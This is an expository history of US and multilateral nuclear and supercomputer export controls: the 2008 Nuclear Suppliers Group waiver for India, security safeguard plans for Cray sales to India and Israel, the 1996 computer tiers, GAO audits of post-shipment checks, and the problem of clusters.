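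Tarapur was the hardest case. In 1963 the United States had promised to supply enriched uranium for the station's two reactors for thirty years, and India had accepted safeguards there but not across its whole nuclear programme. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two more fuel shipments. President Jimmy Carter overrode it, the House of Representatives voted to stop him, and the Senate upheld his decision by 48 votes to 46. Carter's officials argued that if the United States broke its supply promise, India might consider itself free to end safeguards at Tarapur and reprocess the American spent fuel stored there. In 1982 the two governments arranged for France to supply the fuel instead, and the safeguards stayed in place. China and Russia later supplied fuel too.

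Exclusion did more damage to India's electricity supply than to its weapons programme. In the 1980s the government planned 10 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. In 2006 India had 15 reactors totalling 3.04 gigawatts, which produced 2.8% of its electricity, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). China had more than twice that capacity in nine reactors. Tight budgets and slow construction also contributed to India's shortfall.

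India learned to manage without most imports. Its engineers adapted the Canadian power reactor into a standard 220-megawatt design and built heavy-water plants, reprocessing plants and a small breeder reactor, a type that can make more plutonium than it consumes. A second research reactor, Dhruva, began making plutonium for weapons in 1985, and India tested five more devices in 1998. American worries about this programme shaped the terms of a Cray supercomputer sale to India in the 1980s. But uranium remained scarce. Indian ore contains 0.02% to 0.45% uranium, against a world average of 1% to 2%, according to the Indian Express' *Why the Canada uranium deal is crucial for India's nuclear expansion plans*. By 2007–08 fuel was so short that India's power reactors ran at little more than half their capacity.

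### Separating civil from military plants

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade. Bush would ask Congress and the other suppliers to change their rules. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and place the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. Its March 2006 plan offered 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building for safeguards, and would raise the share of capacity under safeguards from 19% to 65% by 2014.

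These figures made the concession look larger than it was. Four of the 14 reactors were already under safeguards, and Russia was building another two of the 14 at Kudankulam on the condition that they would be too. India therefore newly offered eight. The table uses the reactor lists in Varadarajan (2006), *Nuclear separation plan*, and its capacities are approximate.

| Power reactors | Capacity (megawatts) | Position under the plan |
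|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 | 620 | Already under safeguards |
| Kudankulam 1–2 | 2,000 | Under safeguards as a condition of Russian supply |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 1,760 | Newly offered, in stages to 2014 |
| Madras 1–2, Tarapur 3–4, Kaiga 1–4 | 2,400 | Outside safeguards |

India alone decided which plants were civilian, and it could keep a plant off the list merely because it stood on a larger military site. It also kept the right to classify future reactors. It agreed to close CIRUS in 2010 but left out its breeder reactors, including a 500-megawatt prototype then under construction. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American non-proliferation experts thought the types of plant mattered as well as the number, because some pose a much greater risk than others. The prototype breeder, for example, could make about 130 kg of weapons-grade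 plutonium a year, or about 16 times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, according to a 2006 estimate by the physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana. The reactor has taken far longer to build than India planned, and in March 2026 The Indian Express described it as close to operating.

The IAEA board approved a safeguards agreement for India's civilian plants on 1 August 2008. India agreed not to use anything the agreement covered for weapons, for any other military purpose or for "any nuclear explosive device". The last phrase closed the loophole India had used in 1974. The safeguards were to be permanent, though India reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped.

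### The waiver of September 2008

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exception for India. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement, as RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported. The members approved the exception on 6 September. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the decision, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected.

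The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) allowed its members to sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, even though India's other plants remained outside those safeguards. The group had previously judged India as a whole, but it now distinguished between plants within the country. Enrichment and reprocessing technology stayed under the group's stricter rules, and members had to notify one another of approved trigger-list transfers to India. In granting the exception, the group cited India's voluntary commitments to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, maintain effective export controls, sign an Additional Protocol for its civilian plants and not spread enrichment and reprocessing technology.

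The waiver makes no direct reference to what would happen if India tested again (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). It allows any member to call for consultations under a paragraph of the group's guidelines that specifically mentions a nuclear explosion. Members could then agree to stop supplies, but the waiver does not require them to. The United States kept the right to suspend all cooperation after a test. Chellaney criticised this from the Indian side in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010).

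### Imported fuel and domestic uranium

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". One of the critics' main arguments was that importing uranium for civilian reactors would free more of India's scarce domestic supply, which had been divided between power stations and weapons, for weapons use. India could do this without diverting any imported material, so inspectors would find nothing wrong.

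Later trade supports the first half of that argument. According to The Indian Express, imports now meet more than 70% of India's uranium requirements, while domestic production remains essential for weapons. But a reactor such as Dhruva needs only a few tens of tonnes of uranium a year, compared with the 1,884 tonnes that India's reactors required in 2025. India could probably have supplied its existing weapons reactors without the waiver, though it would have generated less electricity.

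Imports would matter much more if India turned one of its uninspected power reactors to weapons production. In normal use, a 220-megawatt reactor burns about 30 tonnes of uranium a year. To make weapons-grade plutonium, its operator would have to remove the fuel after about a seventh of the usual exposure, which would raise consumption to roughly 200 tonnes a year. India could hardly have spared that much uranium in 2007. It could do so more easily now, though nobody has shown publicly that it has.

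The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 at the start of 2025. Its estimates for Pakistan rose from about 60 to 170 over the same period, although Pakistan did not gain similar access to imported uranium. Regional rivalry could therefore account for much of India's increase, so the size of the arsenal does not show whether imported uranium contributed to it.

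Supporters of the waiver argued, correctly, that it would bring more plants under inspection. India also ratified an Additional Protocol in 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014). But the Indian version is much narrower than the standard one and does not give inspectors the same access to undeclared sites. Inspections at India's civilian plants can show that imported fuel stays there, but they cannot limit the weapons programme, which has its own plants and does not need material from the inspected ones.

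### Pakistan and the membership bid

Critics also expected other suppliers to ask for their own exceptions. China had already built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and was building a second when the group approved the waiver. It later supplied two more there and two much larger ones at Karachi, and construction of a fifth Chashma reactor began in December 2024. All of these sales included IAEA safeguards on the reactors, but the group's rules require safeguards on Pakistan's whole nuclear programme, which Pakistan does not accept.

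China defended the later sales to Pakistan mainly as part of cooperation that predated its entry into the group in 2004. It had long-standing commercial and strategic reasons to help Pakistan, so it might have made the sales even without the Indian waiver. The waiver did weaken the case against the sales, because governments that had just exempted one nuclear-armed country outside the NPT could not easily insist on the rule for another. However, the group has not granted Pakistan or Israel a formal exception.

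India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in 2016. China objected to admitting a country outside the NPT, and some other members also had reservations. Because the group decides by consensus, China's objection was enough to block admission. India was still seeking support in 2026, when Slovakia endorsed a "constructive approach" to its membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. India can therefore buy from the group's members but has no vote on their rules.

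### Trade since the waiver

The waiver has brought India plenty of uranium but few foreign reactors. Imports helped its power reactors recover to about 80% of capacity by 2012–13. India has since bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Russia and Canada, which had supplied the reactor India used for its 1974 nuclear test. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to deliver nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035, for about C$2.6 billion. That averages about 940 tonnes of uranium a year, half of India's 2025 requirement.

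Australia took longer. It signed a supply agreement in 2014, but a parliamentary committee recommended holding back sales until India met conditions on nuclear regulation, inspections and plans for dismantling old reactors. World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026) reports that the two governments completed the export arrangements only in July 2026.

American companies had hoped to sell reactors but have yet to build one under the 2008 bargain. A major obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Keshari (2026), in *India, Canada sign $1.9 bn uranium pact to strengthen energy cooperation*, reports that India loosened its liability rules and opened the sector to private companies about two months before the Cameco deal. India wants to expand its nuclear capacity from 8.8 gigawatts to 100 by 2047, which would require far more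 fuel and probably foreign reactors too. Having several uranium suppliers makes India less vulnerable to any one, and it is also trying to reduce the amount of uranium it needs. Reevely (2026), in *India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada's nuclear lab is helping*, reports that the American consortium running Canada's national nuclear laboratory is helping to develop a fuel that could cut India's uranium purchases.

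## Supercomputers abroad: security plans that governed who could use the machine

India also wanted an American supercomputer so that its weather service could forecast the monsoon, but the same machine could help design nuclear weapons and missiles. As with the CIRUS reactor, checking where the machine was would reveal little about how it was used. From the 1980s, the United States licensed supercomputers to countries it did not fully trust only if the buyer accepted limits on who could use the machine and for what. The document setting out these limits became known as a security safeguard plan.

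Experts disagreed about how much a supercomputer would help a weapons programme. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group that opposed many of these sales, wrote in *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* that a supercomputer can simulate the shock wave that sets off a nuclear warhead, or the forces on a missile in flight. But McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, point out that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests. A supercomputer was therefore more useful for improving a weapon, for example by making a warhead small enough for a missile, than for building a first one.

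### CoCom, Japan and the controls of 1991

The Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's exports. India was not one of CoCom's targets, although India's main arms supplier was the Soviet Union.

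In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Otherwise, a buyer that disliked American conditions could have gone to a Japanese company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that India had shown interest in a Japanese model while its talks with Washington were stuck. The two governments had agreed a month earlier on rules for competing for the order, and Washington was already complaining that Japan was breaking them.

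The White House announced tighter controls on 7 June 1991, after further talks with Japan. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the NPT, would have to accept "strict safeguards against misuse", and the United States and Japan would consult each other before every sale to them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*, the safeguards included constant monitoring by security personnel, inspection of programs, audits of the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it and what types of program they could run.

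*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian computer specialists, divides such safeguards into "hard" controls, which try to prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, which try to detect it. The hard controls of the early 1990s kept nationals of certain countries away from the machine, restricted passwords and applications, and banned connections to networks or remote terminals. As soft controls, staff inspected the usage logs daily and recorded how each program ran.

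This system needed the suppliers to agree. In 1993 the United States raised the threshold in its arrangement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500. CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members could not agree on which countries to control after the Cold War.

### What the buyer signed

BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard terms as they stood after a 2006 change to the EAR. The earlier versions that buyers accepted in the 1980s and early 1990s were stricter in at least one respect, the ban on network connections.

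| Clause | What the buyer accepts |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Only activities that BIS has approved |
| Barred uses | Nuclear explosives; missiles, space rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction; chemical or biological weapons plants; nuclear fuel or heavy-water plants in countries outside the NPT; unauthorised national security work |
| Moves and upgrades | No re-export, in-country transfer or increase in computing power without BIS's consent |
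| Building | A secure site with protection against theft and intruders |
| Software | Must admit only authorised users, limit what they do, detect attempted break-ins and keep logs |
| Security personnel | Arrange round-the-clock monitoring, approve users, control passwords, check the logs, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that break the licence |
| Barred nationals | No access for nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria without US permission |
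| Remote access | None without BIS's consent |
| Breaches | An immediate report to the exporter's representatives, even if the breach is only suspected |
| Inspection | US officials may come at short notice, analyse programs and check users against at least two years of logs |

The security personnel do most of the checking, and the buyer is responsible for their work. This is a serious weakness if the buyer's government wants to run the forbidden calculation, because the people inspecting the logs may answer to that government. The supplier receives reports of breaches and its officials may inspect the computer, but the standard plan does not require it to keep staff on site. Cray Research, the leading American maker, did have people at or near its machines in India and Israel, so individual sales could carry conditions beyond the standard ones.

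The plan defines "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program. The definition excludes retrieving stored data and entering transactions into an approved program, as a bank clerk might. A company that rents AI chips to train its own model would therefore have computational access. Someone who only sends questions to a finished model probably would not, if BIS had approved the program that runs it.

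### Users at other sites

Later security plans could allow remote access, but BIS wanted to know who would have it. Its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from the early 2000s, required every licence application to state whether there would be remote users, where they were and whether their computational access would be full or limited. If remote users had full access and were not tied to a particular application, BIS could require an addendum to the plan for each remote site, which someone at that site, or responsible for it, would usually have to sign.

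If a university wants to share its computer with three outside laboratories that can each write their own programs, the application must name all three, and BIS may ask for three addenda in addition to the university's own plan. A bank whose 200 branches only enter payments into an approved program would need one plan, signed at head office or by the system administrator. The signature also covers remote users, whom the signatory may never meet. In BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, an invented company certifies that it "and all the remote access end-users" will obey the conditions.

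Universities, research institutions and military buyers received closer scrutiny, especially if they planned to give remote users full access. In countries where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion, a university or military buyer would probably also need its own government to certify the plan. The exporter could advise but could not handle the signed document. The buyer had to take it to its government, which then passed it to the US embassy. However, about 90% of licences for these countries carried only the standard plan.

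American officials had a similar problem at home. An interagency record declassified by the CIA discusses what to do about nationals of CoCom's target countries who wanted to use supercomputers at American universities and companies. The options were to keep them out through the visa system, allow limited exceptions, or have the machines' managers monitor them.

In August 2026, BIS still required a signed safeguard plan for licence applications to send high-performance computers to certain countries. Such a plan works best if the remote users are known when the buyer applies, but a cloud provider that rents out chips by the hour will get most of its users after BIS has issued the licence.

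### India's weather computer and the sale that failed

India first asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. After a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The terms were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. India had rejected both as infringements of its sovereignty.

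In October 1987 India settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, priced at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), the government told India's upper house that the larger machine was "not considered releasable", but that the two models had identical processors and used the same technology. A weapons calculation might therefore take about twice as long on the smaller machine, but India could still run it.

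The Cray went into service at India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research and kept it under "direct US security" until 1994. NDTV recalled in 2018 that Cray "used to sit and guard the machine". The supplier's staff apparently watched over the computer, even though India had refused to let Americans run it. Neither account explains what the guards could see or whether they could stop a program.

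The best evidence that the controls had some effect comes from complaints about them. A March 1993 newspaper article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), describes Indian press reports from May 1992 about "American highhandedness". Aeronautical engineers had asked to use the weather computer for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but could not get access. Cray's officials cited the episode as proof that the safeguards worked, and it does suggest that the restrictions were more than a formality. But because these engineers asked openly, the episode is little evidence of whether the guards would have noticed a missile calculation run from a meteorologist's account.

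By then Cray was losing a second Indian sale. In about 1990 it built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American agencies spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up in December 1992. The computer stayed at Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test replacement parts. Its technology was already 11 years old and no other buyer wanted it. A research institute has more kinds of user than a weather service and changes its programs more often, which may partly explain the difficulty. But agencies also disagreed about sales to weather services. In December 1992 the State and Commerce departments were backing a $2 million Cray for China's weather service while the Pentagon tried to block it, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (1992) reported.

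India had meanwhile built its own supercomputer, the Param, which it could use in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. The machine combined as many as 256 transputers, which were small processors designed in Britain. Goodman and colleagues report that more than a million transputers existed and that their main distributor had an office in India, so export controls could hardly stop India from getting them. The Param cost about $350,000 and had 14 buyers by 1993, including two research institutes in Russia.

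Cray's trade director said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, argued instead that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. The dates do not support blaming the Param on the Bangalore dispute, because in 1988 India had already founded the agency that developed it. The earlier struggle over the X-MP/24 is a more plausible cause. It is also unclear how much India had gained. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore Cray, but a machine made of many small processors reaches its theoretical speed only with software that was then scarce and difficult to write. Milhollin was probably right that the controls made India's task harder, but by 1993 they were protecting a much smaller technical lead at a considerable cost to Cray.

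### Israel's university network and a classified site

In 1989 the United States refused Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, an Israeli university, because the university did research on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Five years later the United States approved a 5,225 MTOPS Cray at Tel Aviv University for a computing centre that served Israel's leading universities over a network. These included the Technion, which could therefore use the shared machine remotely despite the earlier refusal.

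Five American agencies argued about the sale for months. The Commerce and State departments supported it, while the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at first opposed it. The Energy Department later changed its vote on the Cray but still opposed several smaller computers for individual universities. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to get caught on a small computer of their own. Cray, the manufacturer, similarly said that a weapons designer would not want to expose secret data and software on an open network.

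The Wisconsin Project reports that Cray's staff would have access to the computer at all times, but would not watch it constantly and could not disable it if they found misuse. A Cray spokesman said the US government would learn of any large, suspicious calculation and could ask Israel for a copy. One official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". The plan allowed Israel to design aircraft on the machine, and even an expert would struggle to tell the airflow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile, so an inspector with the complete program could still lack the evidence for a diplomatic protest.

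A security plan could not control how a machine was used at a site closed to inspectors. Israel's Ministry of Defense wanted a Cray of 2,625 MTOPS for a secret military site, where it would make and break codes for the intelligence services. Experts from five agencies voted against the export in October 1995 because nobody could verify the machine's use there, and Cray itself said it "was going into a black hole", according to *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* in the Wisconsin Project's newsletter, the Risk Report.

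Late in 1995 the United States stopped treating computers below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers. This computer therefore no longer needed a security plan, and officials approved it even though the site was as closed as before. The ministry then asked for permission to upgrade another American computer and use it at the same site.

### What the plans could detect, and at what cost

Under a security plan, an honest reader of the logs could spot an unknown user, an unapproved program or an unexplained jump in computing time, but could not reliably tell what a calculation was for. Goodman and colleagues say that logs give a general idea of how people use a system but cannot identify the problem a program is solving. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium without trusting the plant's operator, but a computer's logs are only as reliable as the people who control the machine. That is why independent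 staff on site are valuable and why buyers objected to them.

A weather service was the easiest kind of buyer to check. It had one main task and ran much the same programs every day, so an unfamiliar program might stand out. At a university, half the programs on the machine might be unfamiliar. Goodman and colleagues suggested starting with uses of little military interest and relaxing the conditions as the buyer proved reliable. They also proposed sending usage data automatically to monitors abroad. The prospect of an upgrade would give the buyer a reason to cooperate for as long as it wanted a faster machine.

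All this was affordable because there were few supercomputers. In the early 1990s, Cray had just over 300 of its main models installed worldwide. Each came from a single supplier and took considerable effort to install, so they were fairly easy to track. Guards added relatively little to the price of a $20 million computer. Nobody could do the same for workstations, the powerful desktop computers used by engineers, because manufacturers sold about 500,000 a year and there was a large second-hand market. Users were also learning to link workstations together. IBM was already advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP (the same family as India's weather computer) at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons.

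## The four computer tiers the United States used from 1996

Security plans suited a trade in a few hundred very expensive machines. By the mid-1990s manufacturers were building fast computers from ordinary workstation processors and selling many of them through dealers. In January 1996 the United States therefore stopped requiring licences for most of these sales. It sorted countries into four tiers, set performance limits for the middle two, and left exporters to judge many customers for themselves. Most of the evidence on how this worked comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

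### Who was in each tier

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the original scheme. The scheme's limits are in MTOPS, the measure of theoretical speed that the United States had used since 1991.

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | None |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, most of Southeast Asia, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
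| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Israel and most of the Middle East | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; above 2,000 for buyers of military or proliferation concern |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer, with a presumption of denial |

An ordinary desktop computer of 1998, with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, was rated at about 408 MTOPS. The lower limit in tier 3 therefore equalled about five such computers, and the higher limit about 17.

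Officials assigned each country to a tier using six criteria: its weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation arrangements, export controls, relations with the United States, any UN sanctions, and licensing history. They put Israel in the same tier as China and Russia, and Hong Kong one tier above China. Hong Kong stayed in that tier after Britain handed it back in 1997. In fiscal years 1996 and 1997, Hong Kong bought 82 American high-performance computers and mainland China bought 77. GAO treated this as a potential risk, which would grow if Hong Kong's export controls became less independent of Beijing.

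A computer could also go to a tier 1 country without a licence and then move on to tier 3. US re-export rules still applied to it. But according to a companion GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), foreign officials said they did not enforce those rules on American computers exported without a licence. German officials said exporters were responsible for knowing the American rules. GAO could not establish whether any computers had left tier 1 improperly.

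The limits came largely from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense departments. They argued that the government could no longer control a computer model once it had been on the market for about two years, because the first owners would start replacing their machines and the maker might not know where the old ones went. They therefore judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and expected those of 7,000 MTOPS to be uncontrollable by 1997.

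GAO found no data behind these figures. The study was also supposed to assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, but its principal author said the government had too little information for that. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the speed that the study already described as uncontrollable.

### Exporters judge their own customers

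Suppose a Chinese telephone company ordered a 5,000 MTOPS computer from an American company in 1996. The exporter could ship it without a licence if the buyer was civilian, but needed one if the buyer was working for the army. The exporter decided which was the case, and no official had to look at the order first.

The Commerce Department published warning signs and invited companies to ask about doubtful buyers. But some officials and people in the industry told GAO that companies could not reliably tell civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, particularly China. Sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell them apart.

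Licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Over the same period, exports of high-performance computers grew from about 300 a year to more than 3,300, and almost 96% were shipped without an individual licence. Most of this growth posed little risk, since 72% of the machines sold between January 1996 and September 1997 went to tier 1, while 220 machines went to tier 3.

The exporters also had to keep records of who used each computer above 2,000 MTOPS and for what purpose. These records were weakest when the manufacturer sold through a dealer. One company obtained statements about how the computers would be used from its dealers, but not from the final customers, and gave the purpose of several sales as "resale". Its reports would have shown an official where a computer went first, but not where it ended up. Another company kept better records by requiring dealers, in its contracts,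 to identify the final user.

The system soon failed to stop exporters from illegally sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The Justice and Commerce departments began investigating this and other sales. On 31 July 1998 the Justice Department announced that IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law. The company received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count. Exporters had also shipped to a military buyer in China without a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999).

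### Ten days' notice under the 1998 defence act

Congress responded in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The exporter needed a licence only if an agency objected in writing within ten days.

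GAO examined the 938 notices that exporters filed between February 1998 and March 1999, more than half of which concerned China. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and required licences for 101, and Commerce sent back nine incomplete notices. Of the 101 resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, often because the exporter had not supplied more information within 30 days. The missing information was typically about the user, the people with remote access, or whoever would install and service the machine. A returned application blocked the sale, as a denial did, unless the exporter applied again.

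The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections, 29 of them to sales to Chinese telephone companies, which its officials said had close ties to the military. Sanctions that followed India's nuclear tests in May 1998 led to objections to most sales to India. The State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds, although Commerce disputed whether the process allowed objections on those grounds.

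Nine of the contested sales were to organisations that had already received American high-performance computers without a licence. Commerce said these nine were only 2.61% of earlier unlicensed exports. GAO replied that they showed the process could identify suspect buyers. The agencies had at least found reasons for concern about buyers whose earlier purchases had gone ahead. But an objection meant only that the buyer might be connected to military work, so the count does not measure how many computers would have gone to a weapons programme.

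Exporters could sometimes avoid the procedure. GAO found cases in which a company cancelled its application and supplied computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Many models also had empty slots for extra processors, so a buyer could in theory import a machine below the limit and upgrade it later without the maker's help. When GAO asked for evidence that countries of concern had done this, the agencies provided none.

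### What inspectors could see

The 1998 act also required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped to a tier 3 country, whether or not the exporter had needed a licence. Embassy staff made some of the visits. Teams from Washington, usually of two agents, made others on trips of two to three weeks, during which they also checked prospective buyers and met businesses.

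Commerce instructed inspectors to find the machine, note its serial number and any upgrade, ask what it was for, and look for signs of military ownership. They also had to ask whether anyone had remote access and why, and consider whether security at the site seemed too strict for an ordinary business.

Exporters reported 390 sales in the first year. GAO found that Commerce had verified 104 of them, or 27%, and had not verified 286.

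| Country | Computers exported | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Others | 35 | 9 | 26 |

Commerce reported that all 104 results were favourable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the count excluded an unfinished case in which a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Two-thirds of the unverified machines were also in China, where American agencies had raised the most objections to buyers.

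Until June 1998 China refused visits on grounds of sovereignty. It then agreed to them under a non-binding arrangement between its trade ministry and the Commerce Department, but only if the Chinese government had issued a certificate for the buyer. That condition ruled out visits to 105 computers shipped before the arrangement. It also ruled out visits to 82 shipped afterwards, because Commerce did not require exporters to obtain certificates until February 1999. Commerce told GAO that asking to see these 187 computers would be futile.

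The backlog kept growing. By 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding, and a senior Commerce official testified that the Chinese government dictated the schedule, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That June, Commerce published a list of 11 foreign parties it had been unable to check, nine of them in China, and told exporters to treat the names as a red flag. The list at least gave buyers who wanted more American goods a reason to cooperate.

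Britain, France and Germany also refused to admit American inspectors, but they carried out the checks themselves and passed on the results.

Even a completed visit could confirm only that the computer was in the right place. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing and that the inspectors had no special training in computing. An expert could learn more by examining the machine's internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive. The inspectors were required to ask about remote users but had little means of checking the answers.

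Commerce was not using the stronger powers it had under security safeguard plans. Its officials told GAO in 1998 that they might have read usage logs in the past but no longer did, had made no short-notice visits, and did no remote monitoring. They regarded monitoring the plans as ultimately the exporter's job, which made the exporter responsible for reporting a customer it probably hoped to sell to again.

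Commerce also complained that the compulsory visits took agents away from investigations, and predicted that rising computer power would soon make it impossible to visit every machine. GAO said that Commerce had no analysis to support this, but computing power was indeed rising. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor had a peak rating of 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. If Congress kept the threshold for visits at 2,000 MTOPS, inspectors would soon have to visit ordinary desktop computers across 50 countries.

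### Raising the limits

The executive branch raised the licensing limits five times between July 1999 and January 2002. The main steps appear in GAO's audits from 1999, 2000 (*Export Controls*) and 2002.

| Date announced | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Military limit of 2,000; tier 2 limit of 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Military limit of 6,500 after six months |
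| February 2000 | 20,000 | Separate military limit still in place |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same limit for military buyers; tier 2 limit of 45,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Merger of tiers 1 and 2, with no licences for either |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | None |

The limit for a military buyer in tier 3 had risen 95-fold in six years. The August 2000 change also removed the performance band in which exporters had to distinguish military buyers from civilian ones. A separate rule still let the government block a computer of any speed if it was going to a weapons programme.

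Officials based these limits on forecasts. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early the next year, so they chose a limit of 28,000. They reasoned that nobody could control a product made by the tens of thousands each month. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), testimony given that May, had already objected that such decisions relied on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales.

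### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

A limit on each computer was also less effective once buyers could join several together. In a cluster, a network links separate computers, and software divides a calculation into parts that they work on at the same time. Suppose a Chinese institute ordered three computers of 24,000 MTOPS each in late 2000. Each would be below the 28,000 MTOPS limit, so the exporter would normally need no licence, but their combined theoretical speed would be 72,000 MTOPS.

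The institute would not get the full benefit of that speed, because the machines lose time distributing the work and exchanging results. But GAO reported in December 2000 that people had already built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. It concluded that the control system was ineffective because it focused on individual machines. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had warned in February that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

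Clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers, according to the Livermore analysis. The necessary software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the programming methods. One Indian computer centre was advertising its own cluster design even though it was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign buyers that need special licences.

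Running a cluster was harder than building one. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that without a manufacturer's software, staff would have to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore officials thought this might be less of a problem for India and China, which had plenty of skilled and inexpensive labour. Some calculations also do not divide well into parts, and some military tasks need answers faster than a cluster can produce them. Controls on the most specialised supercomputers could therefore still have some effect.

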